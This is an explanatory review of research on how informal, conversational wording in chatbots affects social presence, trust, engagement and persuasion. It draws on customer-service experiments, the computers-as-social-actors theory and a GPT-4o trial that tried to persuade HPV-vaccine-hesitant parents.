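# Conversational tone in chatbots: its effects on social presence, engagement and persuasion

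## The question and the terms it uses

Conversational tone is a set of wording choices that make a chatbot's messages read like informal talk, such as casual words, contractions, emoticons, short turns, questions and friendly remarks. A chatbot is a program that exchanges messages with people in ordinary language. Designers write a scripted chatbot's replies in advance, and many customer-service systems work this way. In a language-model chatbot, a large language model (a program that composes text from patterns in a vast amount of existing writing) generates each reply during the conversation. In both kinds, someone decides how formal the replies should be. People usually expect an informal chatbot to feel more like a person, keep users talking longer and persuade them more easily.

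*Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 930 parents who were hesitant about the vaccine against HPV, a virus that causes several cancers. About half of them talked to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, which was instructed to persuade them. For some parents the model wrote in its default style, and for others it was told to be brief and conversational. The conversational version did no better than the default at raising parents' intention to vaccinate, and parents rated it lower for empathy. The trial was published in *JAMA Network Open* in June 2026, according to Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Interpreting the result requires knowing exactly what the researchers changed and what they measured, and the field uses its terms for both loosely.

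### What changes when the tone changes

Take a customer whose parcel is late. A formal reply might run:

> Good afternoon. Your parcel has been delayed at our sorting centre. Delivery is now expected on Thursday. Would you like to be notified when the parcel leaves the centre?

And an informal one:

> Hi Sam! Aww, sorry, your parcel's stuck at our sorting centre :( You'll get it on Thursday. Want me to ping you when it leaves?

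| Cue | Formal reply | Informal reply |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | Good afternoon | Hi |
| Customer's name | none | Sam |
| Sound written out | none | Aww |
| Sympathy | none | sorry |
| Emoticon | none | :( |
| Contractions | none | parcel's, You'll |
| Casual words | delayed, notified | stuck, ping |
| Active instead of passive | is now expected | You'll get it |
| Clipped question | Would you like to | Want me to |
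| Chatbot refers to itself | none | me |

About half of these cues come from the list that *Too Informal?* (Liebrecht, Sander and van Hooijdonk, 2020) used to build a formal and an informal chatbot for a furniture shop. The list includes non-verbal cues, which stand in for a voice or a face (emoticons, capital letters, sounds such as "woohoo", repeated punctuation marks), and verbal cues (contractions, the active voice, casual vocabulary, the present tense). Sam's name and the "sorry" belong to a broader style that public-relations researchers call conversational human voice, which adds personal address and sympathetic remarks to informal language. The two styles overlap in practice. Liebrecht and colleagues meant to vary only formality, but people who used their informal chatbot also found its style more personalised, perhaps because active sentences bring in "you" and "I".

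Each row of the table is a social cue, meaning any feature of a system that people associate with a human partner. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, separate cues from social signals, which are people's interpretations of them. If a reader takes the emoticon to mean "it feels sorry for me", that interpretation is the signal. They classify a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice and a humanlike or animal-like shape as primary cues, each sufficient to provoke a social response. They classify language as a secondary cue, neither sufficient nor necessary for that response. If they are right, a text-only chatbot that relies on its wording is using the weaker kind of cue.

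The two parcel replies also differ in ways that have little to do with tone. The informal one is five words shorter (24 against 29), and it gives Thursday as something close to a promise, while the other gives it only as an expectation. That second difference is a change in content, which would matter if the parcel came on Friday.

Changing a language model's tone has much larger side effects. In the vaccine trial, the default and conversational chatbots had system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user writes) that differed by one sentence, which asked for responses that were "short, conversational, and no longer than 3 sentences". The default chatbot averaged 151 words per turn and the conversational one 48. Over a conversation, the average parent received 873 words from the default chatbot and 377 from the conversational one. The layout also changed. In the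 sample conversation that Sehgal and colleagues print, the default chatbot gives advice in numbered lists with headings, while the conversational one replies in short, plain paragraphs. The trial therefore compares chatbots that differ in length and layout as well as tone.

Other experiments have a milder version of the same problem. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) compared a friendly chatbot with a direct one, both of which guided people along the same route across a map. But the friendly one also offered encouragement, repeated directions when users seemed confused and commented on nearby landmarks. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the comparison as one between overall communication styles.

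### Social presence and its neighbours

Social presence is the feeling that one is dealing with another social being. Short, Williams and Christie introduced the term in a 1976 book on telecommunications and defined it as the "degree of salience of the other person in the interaction". They were comparing media such as the telephone, video and face-to-face meetings. There was always another person, who came across more vividly in some media than in others. The definition has critics even for that purpose. In *Social Presence*, researchers of online group learning judged the 1976 theory's definition ambiguous and its measurement questionable, although they thought the underlying idea, the "realness" of the other person, was clear enough.

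A chatbot user isn't talking to another person, so "social presence" needed a second sense, which Lombard and Ditton supplied in 1997. They began with presence in general, which they defined as "the perceptual illusion of nonmediation". *Vividness, Social Presence, and Persuasion* (Skalski and Tamborini, 2005) adopts the same definition. People under this illusion respond as though the technology were not there. In one form of it, viewers come to treat a character within a medium, such as a television presenter, as an acquaintance. In another, people respond to the medium itself, perceiving a machine that displays social cues as an independent social entity, whether or not they are aware of doing so. Lombard and Xu call this second form medium-as-social-actor presence, and most chatbot researchers mean this when they write "social presence", even where they quote the 1976 definition.

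Researchers measure social presence by questionnaire. In *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human-Chatbot Interaction*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2022) had people look for a mobile phone plan with a chatbot's help and then rate their agreement with "I felt a sense of human contact in the chatbot" from 1 to 7. Four more statements replaced human contact with personalness, sociability, human warmth and human sensitivity. The scale goes back to a 1997 study of e-mail, where the messages came from other people. Liebrecht and colleagues used five similar items, and the average across their chatbots was 3.87, slightly below the neutral midpoint of 4.

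These items are somewhat circular, because three of the five ask about warmth, sensitivity or sociability, which are more or less what a designer adds when making the wording friendlier. A higher score may therefore mean that people felt they had company, or only that they noticed the friendly wording.

Anthropomorphism is one of several concepts closely related to social presence. It means attributing human characteristics, such as feelings, intentions or a personality, to a system. Anthropomorphism concerns what people think the chatbot is like, whereas social presence concerns how the encounter feels. A person may well judge a chatbot to be thoroughly machinelike and still feel for a few minutes that they are dealing with somebody. Researchers often measure anthropomorphism by asking people to rate a system on a scale from "machinelike" to "humanlike". Some also ask how sociable or friendly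 it seemed, and these questions overlap with those used to measure social presence.

Perceived empathy is how far users say the chatbot understood and cared about their situation. People can also rate empathy without having a conversation. In the vaccine trial, some parents only read a public-health text, and they rated its empathy at 2.74 on average, using the same five-point question as the parents who had chatted. The question can therefore also be used to rate how considerate a piece of writing is.

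Trust is a willingness to rely on the system. Derner and colleagues draw on earlier work that links a warm manner to emotional trust, and competence to trust in the system's performance. A change of tone could plausibly raise one kind of trust and lower the other. For example, a chatbot that says "Aww" may be more likeable, but users may be less likely to believe the delivery date it gives.

### Engagement and persuasive effect

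Engagement is how much people take part. Researchers count minutes, turns or words typed, or ask people whether they would like to continue. These measures are all reasonable, but they can give conflicting results for the same conversation. In the vaccine trial, parents wrote an average of 6.9 messages to the conversational chatbot and 4.7 to the default one, which suggests the conversational version was more engaging. But they spent about 251 seconds with it and about 307 with the default, which suggests the opposite. (Everyone had to stay for at least 180 seconds.) Reply length affects both measures, since short replies almost automatically produce more turns and long replies take longer to read. The number of words parents typed was similar, at 69 for the conversational chatbot and 64 for the default.

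A persuasive effect is the change in a stated attitude, an intention or a behaviour, compared with a control group. The control group is needed because people's answers drift between surveys even when nobody tries to persuade them. What the control group sees also matters, since a chatbot may persuade people more than no message does but no more than a good leaflet. Sehgal and colleagues asked parents, before and after the conversation, how likely they were to vaccinate their child within twelve months, on a scale from 0 to 100. They also recorded whether American parents clicked on a link for booking a vaccination and whether parents would donate part of their payment to an immunisation charity. Stated intention rose after both chatbots, but clicks and donations were not detectably higher than among parents who saw no message. Few people click such links whatever they have read, so clicks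 are a weak test of a small effect, but a rise in intention is at best a step towards booking an appointment.

Liking a chatbot is also a separate matter. In the map experiment, people were more satisfied with the friendly chatbot than with the direct one, and they did better at the task with it. But people who had only a list of written directions, and no chatbot, found their way most often.

### Effect sizes, and total against indirect effects

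Some studies use five-point scales and others use seven or a hundred points, so their raw results cannot be compared directly. Cohen's d makes them comparable by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by a standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. For example, if people who talk to an informal chatbot have an average intention to buy of 55 out of 100, people who talk to a formal one average 50, and the standard deviation is 25, then d is 5 divided by 25, or 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that a random person from the informal group outscores a random person from the formal group about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ.

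The value of d depends on which standard deviation is used to calculate it. The conversational chatbot in the vaccine trial raised intention by 7.1 points compared with no message. Sehgal and colleagues divided this by 23.4, the standard deviation left after adjusting for each parent's earlier answer, and got a d of 0.30. Dividing by 34.9, the standard deviation of parents' answers before the trial, would give 0.20. Both calculations are legitimate, but the 0.30 is not directly comparable with a d from a study that used the unadjusted standard deviation.

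The other distinction concerns how an effect comes about. Many chatbot researchers have a chain in mind, in which tone raises social presence and social presence raises whatever the designer is after. The total effect is the whole difference that tone makes to the outcome. The indirect effect is the part that researchers estimate to run through the intermediate variable, here social presence, and the direct effect is whatever remains:

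total effect = direct effect + (effect of tone on social presence × effect of social presence on the outcome)

Suppose an informal tone raises social presence by 1 point, and each extra point of social presence goes with 4 more points of intention to buy. The indirect effect is 1 × 4 = 4 points. If the same tone also makes the shop look careless, which lowers intention to buy by 4 points, the total effect is 4 − 4 = 0. Switching to the informal chatbot would not raise buying intentions, but a researcher could still truthfully report that informal tone improves them through social presence.

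In a study of 122 participants, Liebrecht and colleagues found that the informal style raised social presence by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale, and that higher social presence was associated with a better attitude to the brand. The indirect effect on brand attitude through social presence was 0.20, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The total effect was 0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of that size, though the sample is also too small to rule out a modest benefit. For the rated quality of the interaction, the indirect effect was +0.22, the direct effect −0.48 and the total effect −0.26, which was again indistinguishable from zero.

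The second link in such a chain is also weaker evidence than the first. Experimenters assign tone at random, so they can conclude that tone caused the difference in social presence, but they don't assign social presence itself. Participants who were in a good mood, or whose chat happened to go smoothly, may have given both the chatbot's warmth and the brand higher ratings, and the analysis would then show an effect of social presence that does not exist.

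Sehgal and colleagues call it somewhat unexpected that the conversational chatbot in their vaccine trial did less well, because earlier work had found that informal cues raise social presence, which in turn increases engagement, trust and interaction quality. They cite two studies for this, one of which is the furniture-shop experiment. Its participants rated their interaction with the informal chatbot, if anything, slightly worse, so the vaccine trial's result may be less surprising than they suggest.

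## Theories of why an informal tone should work, and why it might not

The argument for an informal chatbot has three steps. Informal wording gives users a stronger sense that they are dealing with someone, which makes them like and trust the chatbot more. People who like and trust a chatbot talk to it for longer and are more willing to follow its suggestions.

Jeong, Chung and Kim (2022), in *Brands Are Human on Social Media*, tested most of the chain without a chatbot. American college students read a chocolate brand's replies to customers, written in either a casual or a corporate tone. The casual tone made the brand feel more socially present and made students more willing to engage with it on social media. Social presence statistically accounted for all of the increase in willingness to engage, and students who were more willing to engage were also more willing to buy. As in the furniture-shop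 experiment, only the first link, from tone to social presence, was tested by random assignment, though Jeong and colleagues adjusted for students' interest in the product.

### What each link requires

Informal wording can raise social presence only if users notice the informal cues and take them as signs of a partner, and only if social presence has room to rise. Lombard and Xu hold that responsiveness should be enough on its own to provoke a social reaction, and even a stiffly formal chatbot is responsive when it answers the user's question. They do think informal language is more evocative than formal language, and give the example of a water bottle labeled "drink me" instead of "drink it". But the bottle has no other social cues, so informal wording may add less to a chatbot, which already responds to its users.

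Social presence raises trust only if people want to feel that someone is there. Gretry (2017), in *More than Just Words*, found that people were less willing to reveal intimate information to a humanised brand because its human feel made them more embarrassed. A chatbot that asks about debts or a rash may therefore get franker answers if using it feels like filling in a form.

Liking and trust can change what people do only if the decision depends on the messenger. A customer tracking a parcel will leave once they have the answer, however charming the chatbot is. According to one account of language-model persuasion, models persuade mostly by supplying information. If so, a friendlier chatbot that supplies fewer facts may persuade less.

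Even if every link in this chain holds, the effect shrinks at each step because the effects of the links multiply. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that informal wording raises social presence by 0.5 standard deviations, that each standard deviation of social presence raises trust by 0.4 standard deviations, and that trust raises intentions at the same rate. Informal wording would then raise intentions by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 2,450 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that effect. Experiments with a few hundred people would therefore mostly detect the rise in social presence but miss the rise in intentions.

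### Computers as social actors

The idea that a machine can seem like a person owes most to Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University. In his 1992 talk *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass reported that experienced computer users judged computers by social rules, such as the rule that praise from others is worth more than self-praise. By 1996, Nass and colleagues claimed more generally that the social rules that guide how people treat each other also apply between people and computers.

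In the best-known experiment, published in 1994, Nass, Steuer and Tauber tested whether people are polite to computers. People usually give a kinder answer to someone who asks about their own performance than to a third party who asks about it. A computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, tested them, and praised its own teaching. The students then rated it on 21 adjectives, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. Ten students who answered on the same machine gave it an average score of 5.6, and ten who answered on the other gave it 4.5.

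Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, explain results of this kind as mindless behaviour, meaning that people apply a social rule from habit without asking whether it suits a computer. Nass and Byron Reeves argued that this habit evolved. For nearly all of human history only living creatures behaved socially, they reasoned, so the brain reacts to anything that behaves socially as if it were alive. If that is right, everybody should have the habit, and practice with computers should not weaken it.

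The computer in the politeness experiment called itself "this computer", never "I", and used no emotional language, yet students were still polite to it. This supports the general claim that people respond socially to machines, but it is not evidence that informal wording would have made them respond more.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (CASA stands for "computers are social actors"), also failed to replicate the finding. The study followed the original script with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and the average score was 5.7 whether people answered on the same machine or the other one. The 1994 figures imply a Cohen's d of about 1.6, which a sample of 132 is easily large enough to detect. It is too small to rule out a small effect, since the confidence interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.3.

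Heyselaar raises the possibility that participants were polite on both machines, because people now tend to assume that computers share data. Both groups gave about the same rating as the polite students in 1994, which fits this explanation. But Dutch students three decades later may simply have had a higher opinion of the tutor, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

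Heyselaar prefers a third explanation, that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. The students tested in 1994 knew word processors and e-mail, but a computer that commented on their answers was new to them. This would explain why later experimenters found social responses to some devices and not to others. The theory is rather hard to test, because it is easy to call a technology familiar whenever the effect is missing. Heyselaar lists robots as novel in a 2016 study that found the effect and as familiar in a 2021 study that didn't. Better evidence comes from comparing people of different ages on the same task. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports no effect among adults aged 18 to 29, but finds that it persists among older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51. Heyselaar's participants were 23 on average, which is within the younger group's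 age range.

An older experiment limits the claim that people treat computers as they treat other people. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz (2003) had 130 students discuss by text which salvaged items would matter most after a plane crash in the desert. All the students received replies from the same script, in either an assertive or a deferential version, but some believed the replies came from a computer program and others from a student next door. Those who believed they were talking to a student wrote more per comment (35 words against 28) and made far more remarks about the relationship, such as compliments, personal disclosures and the occasional hostile comment (11.9 against 2.8). Both groups noticed the difference in tone about equally. People can therefore notice a machine's tone and still respond to it less socially than they would to a person.

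Another behavioural sign would be users shifting their wording towards the chatbot's, as people often do with someone they want to be close to. Derner and colleagues looked for this in their map experiment and found only limited, selective shifts.

Defenders of the theory reply that a desktop computer is the wrong test. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that chatbots and language models are still emerging technologies and that they give richer social cues than a desktop computer could. The second reason seems stronger, since chatbots are quickly becoming ordinary. But it is an expectation, and the politeness experiment neither supports nor contradicts it. The University of Florida's *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users’ Social Response to Emerging Technologies* offers some support. It summarizes research in which mindless reactions explained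 social responses to a range of newer devices better than deliberate ones did.

*The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes a middle position. With enough practice, people may stop borrowing habits from human conversation and learn separate ones for dealing with machines. They would then judge a chatbot by how chatbots normally write, so someone used to tidy, thorough answers might find a jokey one odd.

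### Whether the tone suits the speaker

Role theory, from social psychology, is one explanation of why an informal tone can seem odd. People judge a partner's behaviour by whether it suits the partner's role, so a remark that is pleasant from a friend can be presumptuous from a stranger. *Don't pretend to be my friend!* (Gretry, Horváth and colleagues, 2017) applied this to brands on social media. An informal style raised trust in brands that people already knew and lowered trust in brands they didn't know. People thought the style was appropriate only for the familiar brands.

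If the same rule governs chatbots, an informal message like "Hi Sam! Aww, sorry" should help a shop that Sam has used for years and hurt one that Sam found this morning. Liebrecht and colleagues tested this with their furniture-shop chatbots and found that familiarity with the brand made no difference to how appropriate people found the informal style. They conclude that people don't assign chatbots different roles according to the brand. But with about 30 people in each of four groups, they could easily have missed a modest difference.

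Role theory could still hold despite this result if a chatbot's role depends on its job and not its brand. Derner and colleagues cite earlier work in which people found friendly or informal styles unsuitable for strongly goal-directed tasks. If the role does depend on the job, an informal tone may suit a chatbot that sells festival tickets, while one that advises parents on a vaccine should sound like a nurse. But many good nurses are informal, so it isn't obvious what tone that implies.

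### Expectations that a chatbot then disappoints

People have expectations of a chatbot before they use it, and researchers call a failure to meet them an expectancy violation. Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Blame the Bot* that people assume anything human-like can plan, communicate and recognise emotions. Human-like features therefore raise expectations, so the same mediocre service falls further short. Angry customers should mind most, since anger makes people look for someone to blame and punish.

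In one of their experiments, 197 people imagined that a new camera had arrived broken and that a replacement wouldn't come before their trip. Some read extra details meant to make them angry, such as being passed from one representative to another. They then chatted with either "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", who had a picture and said "I", or "the Automated Customer Service Center". The chat ended with a promise that someone would be in touch. Angry participants gave Jamie 2.09 stars out of five and the automated centre 2.58. Neutral participants rated Jamie slightly higher (3.44 against 3.16), but the difference could be due to chance. In a parallel experiment with a sad scenario, people clearly preferred Jamie (2.53 against 1.90). So the penalty is linked to anger rather than to bad moods in general.

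Crolic and colleagues also analysed 461,689 chats with a telecommunications company's chatbot. The chatbot appeared to every customer as the same cartoon young woman, so the researchers counted how often customers used its name, as a sign that they were treating it as human. Among customers whose messages contained angry words, those who used the name gave lower ratings. Among the other customers, using the name made no difference to ratings. This is fairly weak evidence, because customers rated only 7.5 per cent of the chats and an angry customer who types a chatbot's name may be sarcastic.

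In the later experiments, the human-like chatbot did no damage when it solved the problem, and the damage faded when the researchers led people to expect less of it. Because the researchers set those expectations themselves, this is better evidence for the mechanism than a statistical estimate of an indirect effect would be.

It is less clear how far the result carries over to tone, because the human-like features were a name, a face and the word "I", with no slang or emoticons. A name and a face may well make a chatbot seem competent, but an informal word like "Aww" may not. A chatbot that sounds like a teenager could even lower users' expectations, which would make its failures less disappointing.

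The harm also depends on the chatbot falling short of expectations. Crolic and colleagues cite a 2017 forecast that chatbots would not reach believable human intelligence before 2029, which now looks wrong. A language model that answers well disappoints its users less. Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Machines*, recommend that designers match human-like cues to what a system can do. By that logic, a more capable chatbot can have a more human manner, and expectancy violation should matter less for the vaccine chatbot than for the bots of 2017.

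### Trust in a machine because it is a machine

The machine heuristic is a mental shortcut by which people assume that a machine is precise, objective and unemotional, and trust it for that reason. A chatbot that jokes or expresses sympathy undermines this assumption and loses some of the credibility that came with it. Jonas and Taddicken, in *Empathic, humorous, and…trustworthy?*, contrast this with the social presence heuristic, by which people like and trust a chatbot more when it behaves like a human. The same person may use both heuristics, so a friendlier style could raise or lower trust overall.

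Jonas and Taddicken had 36 people in Germany watch a 9.5-minute video in which a voice-based AI answered questions about nutritional supplements. Viewers used a slider to rate the AI's trustworthiness second by second from 0 to 100, and the average was 66. Every humorous remark coincided with a sharp drop, to between 33 and 39, but trust recovered quickly. The first sympathetic remark coincided with a milder dip to 51, and the other three with no notable change. Most of the high points came after the AI cited sources, qualified its statements or explained risks.

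This is roughly what one would expect from the machine heuristic, at least for jokes. But viewers saw a single scripted video and there was no humourless version for comparison, so some of the drops may reflect bad jokes. Viewers also watched somebody else's conversation, which is different from taking part in one. And contractions and short sentences are much milder than a joke about supplements, so the drops are weak evidence about informal wording in general. In a second study, with 503 people online, two of the four groups the researchers identified were largely unmoved by either humour or sympathy.

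The heuristic applies only if people know they are dealing with a machine. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* (2026) adds that telling users they are talking to an AI does not remove the human-like cues but may change how users interpret them. Experiments that clearly label the chatbot as an AI may therefore find less benefit from a friendly tone than those that leave people unsure.

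The table shows the expected effect of an informal tone compared with a formal one, where + means a gain, − a loss and 0 no difference. Most of the signs for persuasion are extrapolated from trust, since neither Gretry and colleagues nor Jonas and Taddicken measured persuasion. More social presence is consistent with nearly every account, including those in which an informal tone backfires, so an experiment that measures only social presence can't distinguish between them.

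| Account | Social presence | Trust | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers as social actors | + | + | + |
| The same, if the response fades with familiarity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Role theory, tone suits the speaker | no clear prediction | + | + |
| Role theory, tone does not suit the speaker | no clear prediction | − | − |
| Expectancy violation, chatbot solves the problem | + | 0 | 0 |
| Expectancy violation, chatbot disappoints an angry user | + | − | − |
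| Machine heuristic | + | − | − |

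## Experiments with scripted customer-service chatbots

Most of the evidence that informal chatbots work better comes from customer service. Liebrecht and colleagues cite a 2018 industry survey in which a quarter of chatbot users said they avoided chatbots that could not chat in a friendly manner. But they also cite research in which people used customer-service chatbots mainly to get information quickly, and a friendly tone does little to make that faster.

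Scripted chatbots suit research on conversational tone because their designers write every reply. Researchers can give two groups the same facts in the same order and change only the wording. In the vaccine trial, by contrast, one extra sentence in the instructions cut the text that parents received by more than half. Few researchers using scripted chatbots have changed only the wording, however, and the best-known experiment changed several things at once.

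### Emma and ChatBotX

Araujo (2018), in *Living up to the chatbot hype*, asked people to change the delivery address on an order from a fictitious online flower shop through one of two chatbots. "Emma" used informal language, and people opened the chat with "hello" and closed it with "goodbye". "ChatBotX" used formal, computer-like language, and people typed "start" and "quit". Neither had a picture. Half the participants first read that the agent ran on artificial intelligence, and the rest read only that it was a virtual agent. Araujo recruited mostly through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed answers from 175 people, 91 per cent of whom had changed the address.

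Participants rated Emma as more human than ChatBotX, by 1.17 points on a seven-point scale from machinelike to humanlike. They also rated her 1.39 points higher on a ten-point scale of how likeable, sociable, friendly and personal the chatbot was. Araujo measured social presence with seven questions, such as how alone people felt and how much they felt the chatbot was responding to them. Here the published statistics imply that Emma led by only about 0.3 points out of ten, and a gap of that size would turn up by chance nearly a third of the time.

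Liebrecht and colleagues report no direct effect of conversational tone on social presence, which is right for the sample as a whole. But among people who had read about artificial intelligence, Emma, the informal chatbot, scored 1.03 points higher than the stiffer ChatBotX. This was mainly because ChatBotX scored 0.95 points lower with the AI introduction than with the neutral one. Emma with the AI introduction scored about the same as ChatBotX with the neutral one, and under the neutral introduction Emma seems to have scored slightly below ChatBotX. The result is therefore better described as a penalty for a stiff chatbot that people believe to be AI than as a bonus for an informal one. It is also fairly fragile, because each of the four groups had only about 44 people.

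Araujo suggests that mentioning AI reminds people that they are talking to a machine, unless human-like cues distract them. The expectancy account would also fit, since people who are told to expect artificial intelligence may be disappointed by a chatbot that sounds mechanical.

The weak overall effect on social presence has two plausible explanations. Araujo suggests that exchanging messages in a chat window already makes people feel that someone is there, so the wording adds little. Liebrecht and colleagues point to the questionnaire instead, and recommend asking about warmth, intimacy and sociability. If they are right, informal wording makes a chatbot seem warmer but not more present, and whether a study finds an effect depends largely on which questionnaire it uses.

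The effects on how people saw the company were also modest. People who talked to Emma rated the company 0.21 points higher on a seven-point scale (confidence interval −0.16 to 0.57) and were 0.30 points more satisfied (−0.06 to 0.66), but neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Only their emotional connection, meaning agreement that the company "actually cares about me" and understands them, was clearly higher, by 0.53 points. Araujo estimates that social presence accounted for 0.24 points of this difference.

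That last result needs caution. The standard error, which measures how uncertain an estimate is, was 0.04 for emotional connection, compared with 0.19 for attitude and 0.18 for satisfaction. The same people answered all three sets of questions, and their answers on emotional connection were the most spread out, so a standard error of 0.2 or slightly more would be normal. The indirect effect is even odder, because it is the product of two links, and the first, from Emma's style to social presence, was indistinguishable from zero. The product can hardly be more certain than that link. The most likely explanation seems to be an error in this one analysis. Emma may well have raised emotional connection, because an effect of 0.53 would probably still be distinguishable from zero with a normal standard error, but little evidence supports the claim that social presence was responsible.

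### Taking the informal style apart

Emma had a human name as well as informal language, and Araujo does not specify what made the language informal. Liebrecht and van der Weegen (2019), in *Menselijke chatbots* ("Humanlike chatbots"), were more explicit about the wording. Their 125 participants talked to one of two versions of a travel company's chatbot. "Booky" used 16 elements of conversational human voice, including greeting customers by name, writing "woohoo" and wishing them fun on their trip. "Bookbot" used none of them and had the brand's logo as its picture. Booky increased social presence, which in turn improved people's attitude to the brand and made it seem warmer. It did not affect how competent the brand seemed. Because the 16 elements, the name and the picture all changed together, their effects cannot be separated.

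The same research group, Liebrecht and colleagues, then narrowed the bundle to eight cues for the furniture-shop experiment. For a later pair of experiments with a Dutch travel chatbot, van Hooijdonk and Liebrecht (2021), in *Chatbots in the tourism industry*, counted how often each cue appeared. The table combines the two lists.

| Cue | Informal example | Formal example | Times used in the travel chatbot |
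|---|---|---|---|
| Emoticons | smiling face | none | 21 |
| Capital letters | BYE, THANKS | none | 6 |
| Sounds written out | Aww, woohoo | none | 9 |
| Punctuation | ???, !!! | ?, ! | 8 |
| Contractions and shortenings | That's, ASAP | That is, as soon as possible | not on the list |
| Active or passive voice | You ordered four chairs | Four chairs were ordered | 44 |
| Vocabulary | Great, awesome | none | not on the list |
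| Tense | Do | Would | not on the list |
| Form of "you" | informal Dutch "you" | formal Dutch "you" | 45 |

Two-thirds of the changes in the travel chatbot were grammatical, and the rest included emoticons and words like "woohoo". English does not distinguish between a familiar and a polite "you" as Dutch does, so an English chatbot cannot copy that part of the style.

In the furniture-shop experiment, people rated the informal chatbot's style at 5.48 for informality on a seven-point scale and the formal one's at 3.78. This difference is large (Cohen's d of about 1.5), so participants noticed it. But 3.78 is close to the midpoint of 4, so the experiment compared a clearly informal chatbot with a fairly neutral one. It provides little evidence about how people react to a stiff, formal chatbot.

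Van Hooijdonk and Liebrecht ran two experiments, each with about 100 people who booked flights and hotels through a chatbot. In the first, the informal version had 133 informal features across 47 messages. It raised social presence on a seven-point scale by 1.89 points for an unknown travel brand and by 1.24 for TUI, a large travel company. In the second, they added 25 friendly remarks to 51 messages without changing the grammar. These included jokes ("London! Give our regards to the Queen"), sympathy, thanks, apologies and good wishes. Researchers call such remarks invitational rhetoric because they invite the customer to keep talking. The remarks raised social presence by 2.38 points for TUI and by 1.01 for the unknown brand.

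Averaged over the two brands, 25 friendly remarks raised social presence about as much as 133 small changes of wording. The comparison is rough, because different people took part in each experiment and some of the jokes came with emoticons, but it suggests that a sympathetic or humorous remark adds more to social presence than a contraction does.

The second experiment also bears on role theory. A joke from TUI raised social presence much more than the same joke from an unknown company, which resembles the rule that Gretry and colleagues found for brands on social media. Informal grammar did not show this pattern. It seemed to help the unknown brand more, though the difference could be chance. In the furniture-shop experiment, the informal style had seemed to lower interaction quality for an unknown brand because people found it inappropriate (−0.37 points, against −0.06 for the well-known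 brand), but the estimates were too imprecise to tell the two brands apart. Perhaps people now accept casual grammar from any company but are suspicious of jokes from unfamiliar ones.

Cues also affect one another. According to the article *Texting with Human-like Conversational Agents*, using only non-verbal cues made a chatbot seem less human, while adding verbal cues or a human identity made it seem more human. Tsai and Chuan (2024) also report an interaction in *How Effective Are Anthropomorphic Chatbots?* In late 2019 they had 168 people in Taiwan chat with a Red Bull chatbot that offered short videos. The chatty version asked how people's day was going, sent memes to cheer them up and replied to a compliment with "You're making me blush". The plain version said "great", and it asked for people's names but never used them, so some of the difference between the versions may reflect a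 dislike of being ignored.

The chatty version seemed warmer on average, at 4.86 against 4.30 out of seven. But the gain came entirely from the version with a human name and face, whose warmth rose from 3.09 to 4.46. When the chatbot called itself Red Bull's bot and had a picture of the product, chattiness made no detectable difference to warmth, although it made the chatbot more entertaining (5.97 against 5.13). The bot without a human identity also seemed much warmer overall, at 5.33 against 3.83. Tsai and Chuan had predicted the opposite. They suggest that people were amused by the contrast between sociable talk and an obvious machine, which may explain the entertainment scores but doesn't really explain the warmth scores.

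Where these experiments measured engagement, they used questionnaires. Tsai and Chuan, for example, asked people how immersed they had felt in Red Bull's website. Rhim and colleagues measured engagement more directly in an experiment with a chatbot that conducts surveys. *Understanding Users’ Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, a literature review, reports that people spent more time with a humanised version than with a plain one, were more satisfied and disclosed more about themselves. They also gave more answers that made them look good, which is a drawback when a survey needs accurate data.

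### Friendliness against competence

*Effects of Humanlikeness and Conversational Breakdown on Trust in Chatbots* (Law, Følstad and van As, 2022) compared how trust is affected by making a chatbot friendlier and by making it fail less often. In the study, 251 people, mostly in Britain and the United States, asked a fictitious bank's chatbot about loan rates, how to apply for a loan and an appointment with an adviser. One version, "Robin", had a human face, used "I" and was "happy to help". The other version called itself the automated customer service agent and replied to a question it could not understand with "Request not identified."

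The researchers also staged failures in the second task. The chatbot understood some people at once, understood others only when they rephrased the question, and never understood the rest.

On a seven-point scale of general trust, Robin averaged about 0.36 points higher than the automated agent. A misunderstanding that the chatbot recovered from lowered trust by about 0.32 points, and one that it never recovered from lowered it by about 1.65. The friendly manner therefore raised trust by roughly as much as one extra request to rephrase a question lowered it. Friendliness accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in trust, and the chatbot's performance accounted for about 23 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair, because a chatbot that never answers is an extreme case of bad performance and Robin is only a mild case of friendliness. Even so, Law and colleagues found no sign that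 human-likeness protected trust when the chatbot failed. People who got no answer rated the second task about 1.4 out of seven with either version.

There was also no sign that human-likeness made failure worse, as expectancy violation would predict. After an unrepaired failure, general trust was 3.46 for Robin and 3.29 for the automated agent. Crolic and colleagues found the penalty among angry customers, and people are unlikely to get very angry about an imaginary loan, so the two findings do not conflict.

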